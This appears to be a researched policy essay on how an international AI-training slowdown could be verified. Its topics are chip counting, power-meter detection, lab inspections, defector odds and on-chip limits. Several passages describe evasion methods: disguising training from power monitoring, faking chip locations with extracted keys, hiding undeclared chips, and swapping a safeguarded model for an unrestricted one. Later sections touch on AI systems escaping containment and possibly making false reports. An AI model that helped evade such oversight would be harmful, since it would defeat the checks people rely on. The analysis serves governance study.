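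The forecast also concerns limits on military AI, whereas a slowdown would restrict all training above a certain size, regardless of who ordered it or why. Inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from running finished ones, but not an army's model from a bank's. Instruments might be able to make that distinction, though inspections could still reveal too much.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should regulate how others use AI rather than what AI they possess. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. This approach might work for attacks by AI-controlled weapons, but it could not slow AI development.

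### Counting chips through the supply chain

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. All chips pass through a narrow supply chain, while hidden sites may be difficult to find. Developers are also learning to train one model across several locations, so a state might not need a single large site.

Under this scheme, inspectors use declarations and visits to locate existing chips, and monitor the factories that make new ones. The simplest way to make sure the chips then stay in place is to count them and install cameras, which inspectors could start doing at once if governments let them in. Alternatively, each chip could report its location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. The chip would need a secret digital key to identify itself, and a state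 that extracted the key could fake the location.

The weak point in detecting a secret AI project is the initial count of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that producers have made 20.2 million AI chips and that researchers can trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. If those chips are comparable to H100s, they could fill ten clusters of 100,000 each, although nobody has shown that any one state holds them. Hiding even one such cluster would be difficult, but these estimates don't rule it out.

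A chip count works best against a hostile state that has to import its chips. If the state makes its own, inspectors need continuous access to its factories, which the state can refuse.

### Checking what known data centres are doing

Most of the world's AI chips are in places that governments already know about, but a state could mix forbidden work with permitted work there. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification hard. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss, and that better methods will rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too.

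Under these assumptions, they find that states cannot yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. In one of their schemes, engineers would install simple monitoring devices in each data centre, and the parties would build another data centre that all of them had checked and trusted. There they could test information about each other's work without exposing the secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar approach, in which the trusted site repeats samples of a company's declared work to see whether the results match, though they call building a site that both governments trust "a tall order".

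Harack and colleagues offer a plausible route, but five years is a long time in this field. If the United States and China wanted a slowdown next year, they would have to begin with cruder methods.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a state which defeated one would still face the others:

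- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

Each layer has to check whether the data centre did the declared work, whether that work was allowed, whether the data centre also did undeclared work, and whether the state has other chips that nobody knows about. A rational cheat will choose whichever violation inspectors are least likely to notice. If they would catch a false declaration 90 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time, the system's overall detection rate is about 30 per cent.

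Baker and colleagues design their six verification layers for states determined to conceal a breach, but they warn that such states could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers have made much more progress. The other three layers, which rely on people and spies, are ready now. Baker and colleagues say the success of whistleblowing depends on "the number and loyalty of accomplices". An autocrat can reduce the number and enforce the loyalty, so his power weakens two of the three ready layers more than any of the others.

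They also suggest a way to decide whether a company or its government is to blame for a violation. A government should notice breaches on its own territory before foreigners do, and if it fails to report one, other states could treat it as complicit. That would discourage a ruler from blaming companies for his own violations. But it could be unfair, since Beijing apparently did not know for years how much CFC-11 its factories were making.

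Power meters may become the first practical technical tool for detecting secret AI training. When thousands of chips train a model in step, a data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking that rhythm, tested on simulated data. With a meter taking at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

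They then tested eight kinds of disguise, and only one worked. In its strongest form, that disguise hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day they still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguised runs also needed between 1.9 and 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same result.

These results are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart's 2024 judgement that power readings would probably not identify the work of a determined state. But they come from a simulation, and inspectors must know about a data centre before they can meter it. At the study's false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a day, meters at 500 data centres would also produce a false alarm about every two days. After Iraq, governments have reason to agree beforehand how they would investigate an alarm.

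### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would go beyond monitoring and halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival.

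The treaty would ban any training run of more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site.

The low limit on chips is important because a large cluster can reach the banned level of computation quickly. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach that level, while a hidden cluster of 100,000 would need about seven hours. No inspector could expect to catch such a short run in progress. The chip limit makes the cluster itself a violation, so other states can detect the violation at any time while the cluster exists.

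Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or helps states evade monitoring. Inspectors would check whether permitted training runs used any new methods, which would suggest forbidden research. To find the research itself, the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could realistically keep track of many of them.

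A hostile state could still forbid those people to speak honestly. An algorithm takes up little space and its author may have tested it on very few chips, so this part of the treaty has the same weakness as the BWC. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but would become less effective as AI advances. They also accept that governments are not yet willing to adopt it.

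### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Choussat and Khoja argue that a slowdown could begin without new technology. Under their proposal for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, computer code and records of how the company used its chips, but could not change anything. They could also question employees and use AI agents to search for suspicious activity. Much of the evidence already exists, because many companies record employees' screens and keystrokes.

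The most convincing proposal for detecting an unauthorised project inside a known company is for inspectors to compare the staff's answers with thousands of records made at the time. A false account of a whole laboratory's daily work would be hard to keep consistent. UNSCOM could not make this comparison after Iraq had destroyed most of its papers.

Whole-lab inspection would do much less against a military project that the ruler had ordered himself. He could admit inspectors to every commercial laboratory and run the project elsewhere, with chips that he had never declared. Choussat and Khoja rely on chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data to find such a project. Whole-lab inspection therefore has the same gap as the other proposals, although it would force a cheating government to build a separate organisation, and engineers who disappeared from a company might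 reveal the project.

### Better monitoring is also better spying

Each of these methods reveals more than whether a state is complying, and Coe and Vaynman say this is why states resist inspection. Daley argues that AI makes the problem worse, because software that can find a forbidden training run in a mass of data can also find other secrets there. Repeated reports of chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures may show how reliable a country's computers are. A government that hands over harmless-looking data today must also consider what a rival's better software could learn from it in five years.

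He recommends designing each monitoring channel to carry only the information needed to judge compliance, and letting the inspected side verify what the other has collected and kept. For example, data centres could report whether a run stayed below the limit without describing the model. Baker and colleagues also want tests that reveal little more than a pass or fail. Daley says nobody yet knows whether such filtering would work against a hostile state.

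Choussat and Khoja think the leading laboratories are so easy to spy on that inspectors would learn little that foreign governments could not steal anyway. This is plausible for companies whose staff often change jobs and share ideas on internal message boards. But it is a poor argument for letting inspectors into a data centre that also serves an intelligence agency, and both countries are likely to have such data centres.

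Even with good instruments, governments would still have to decide how much certainty is enough. During the Cold War, critics of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and they treated the mere possibility as a reason to reject the ban. Daley expects the same in arguments over AI. An American senator who disliked a slowdown could describe a hypothetical way of cheating and demand more intrusive checks, which would give China more reason to refuse.

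### How little time there would be

Nobody knows how likely a secret programme is to be exposed in any given year, but suppose the chance is 10 per cent. A programme that lasts 14 years would then have a 77 per cent chance of exposure, compared with 10 per cent for a project that needs only one year. The chance of staying hidden for all 14 years is 0.9 to the power of 14, or about 23 per cent.

| Yearly chance of exposure | One-year project | Two-year project | 14-year programme |
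|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 19 per cent | 77 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 30 per cent | 51 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 60 per cent | 84 per cent | More than 99 per cent |

To catch the one-year project as often as the 14-year programme, other states would need about a 12 per cent chance of discovering it each month. But of the weapons violations in the earlier table, only the Krasnoyarsk radar was discovered within about two years.

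Some features of AI would make early exposure more likely. A register of chips could show that thousands were missing before anyone had used them. Meters could send readings continuously, whereas inspectors visit only occasionally. A right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice and good intelligence on chip factories and power companies would also help. An agreement can also allow more time for detection by banning the preparations. If assembling an undeclared cluster is illegal, the violation begins when the state starts collecting chips, perhaps a year or more before it trains anything.

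Inspectors would still struggle to decide how often to visit. The IAEA can use a state's stocks and equipment to estimate its breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that AI has no equivalent, because nobody can reliably predict what a given amount of training will produce. Inspections every three months might be ample for some kinds of project but useless for others.

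Scher and Thiergart would rather have chips block forbidden work than have inspectors report it later. A tamper-resistant processor beside each chip would check the instructions going in and out and stop a training run that exceeded the limit. This would prevent the late discoveries that Daley warns about. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. The device could not stop work on chips that had never been fitted with it.

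### Fewer people who could defect

Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people, and one of them, Pasechnik, exposed it when he defected in October 1989. Most of the others knew too little to reveal much. If the share with the highest clearance was the same throughout Biopreparat as at Vector (30 of 4,200), about 214 people knew the details. Together they would have worked about 3,100 years between March 1975 and Pasechnik's defection.

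One defection for every 3,100 years of work by informed insiders is a very crude rate, since it depends on a single event and the records of one institute. At that rate, a one-year AI project would have about a 28 per cent chance of producing a defector if 1,000 people knew its purpose, 3 per cent if 100 did, and below 1 per cent if 20 did. Insiders can now send documents abroad in seconds, which might raise the rate, but police can also watch them more closely than the KGB could.

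AI is already taking over some of the work those people would do. Scher and colleagues noted in late 2025 that some large technology companies said AI wrote a substantial part of their code. In 2026, employees of the leading AI companies and the drafters of China's AI Safety Governance Framework worried about the automation of AI research.

This evidence shows the direction of change, but not how small a secret team could become. Writing code is only part of AI research. People still choose which experiments to run, and a project that could not hire openly would have fewer experts to correct its mistakes. But a government would not need to automate everything. If AI agents allowed 50 trusted researchers to do what once took 1,000, the government could choose people with relatives in the country and a record of loyalty, and pay them well. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had to trust thousands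 of scientists, many of whom disliked the work.

A secret AI project would still need technicians to repair the chips, engineers to supply the electricity and officials to arrange the money. They could tell a foreign government that a large data centre existed, which might be enough if the agreement required its declaration. But they would not necessarily know what it was for. A technician who replaces a faulty chip sees much the same thing whether the chip is training a forbidden model or serving a shopping website, so the ruler would not need the Soviet system of cover stories to keep the technician ignorant.

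Replacing people with AI agents also uses more compute. A project with a thousand automated researchers would need chips to run them as well as chips to train its new models. It would have fewer human witnesses but a larger physical presence, so other states would have to rely less on defectors and more on chip counts and power readings.

### Could the AI systems report a breach?

Scher and Thiergart suggest that states could agree to build AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think developers could probably achieve this for 2024 systems with a few years of research, but that more capable systems might be extremely difficult to control in this way. If it worked, a ruler could not use an ordinary commercial model to do the work of a forbidden project and would first need a model without the safeguard.

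A ruler who controls the developers could probably get a model that carries out improper requests, by ordering them to remove the safeguard or train a separate model without it. Foreign inspectors could test the official version and find that it refused every improper request, while the secret project used another. They would need proof that the model they had tested was the one in use, and for a hidden data centre they would have no model to test.

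Getting an AI system to report a breach would be harder than getting it to refuse to take part in one. The system would have to recognise that the work was illegal even if its instructions described it as medical research. It would also need a way to contact someone outside, and the operators of a secret project would try to cut off every such connection. The hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that developers do not always contain their systems, but they are not evidence that a model would inform a foreign government about a treaty violation.

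Governments would also have to decide whether to believe such a report. The system might have misunderstood its instructions, or someone might have induced it to make a false accusation. Curveball's fabricated claims about germ factories show how much harm an unchecked source can do. A message from an AI system would be most useful if it gave inspectors something to verify, such as the location of a data centre or the serial numbers of its chips.

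The records of automated work may be more valuable to inspectors than any deliberate report. Human researchers can agree on something in conversation and leave no record, but AI agents work through instructions, code and stored results, which inspectors with access to the computers could examine. A government can delete or falsify these files, but it would also have to make them agree with the chip register and the power readings.

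### What would remain hard to see

More efficient training methods would gradually weaken every limit based on compute. If researchers halved the compute needed for a particular model each year, a project that requires 100,000 chips today would need 6,250 after four years, and other states would have much more trouble finding it. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could indefinitely stop states from reaching a fixed level of capability. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences. A longer slowdown would probably require limits on making chips and on large experiments with new methods.

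Longer reasoning and post-training can also improve a finished model without another large training run. Daley therefore considers training compute useful to monitor for now but a poor permanent measure of what AI can do. Inspectors inside a laboratory could notice these improvements by testing its models regularly. Outside a known laboratory, the work might use too few chips to attract attention. Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, because checking smaller ones would intrude on a great many ordinary computer users.

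Chips that a state acquired before the agreement pose a more immediate problem. If Beijing or Washington expected a slowdown, it could set some aside while that was still legal, then leave them out of its first declaration, as Libya left out its mustard shells. Monitoring factories would not find them. Old chips wear out and use more electricity than new ones for the same work, so the stock would lose some of its value, although better training methods could offset part of this loss. Inspectors would therefore need to search hardest in the first few years, when they had the least experience and the poorest records.
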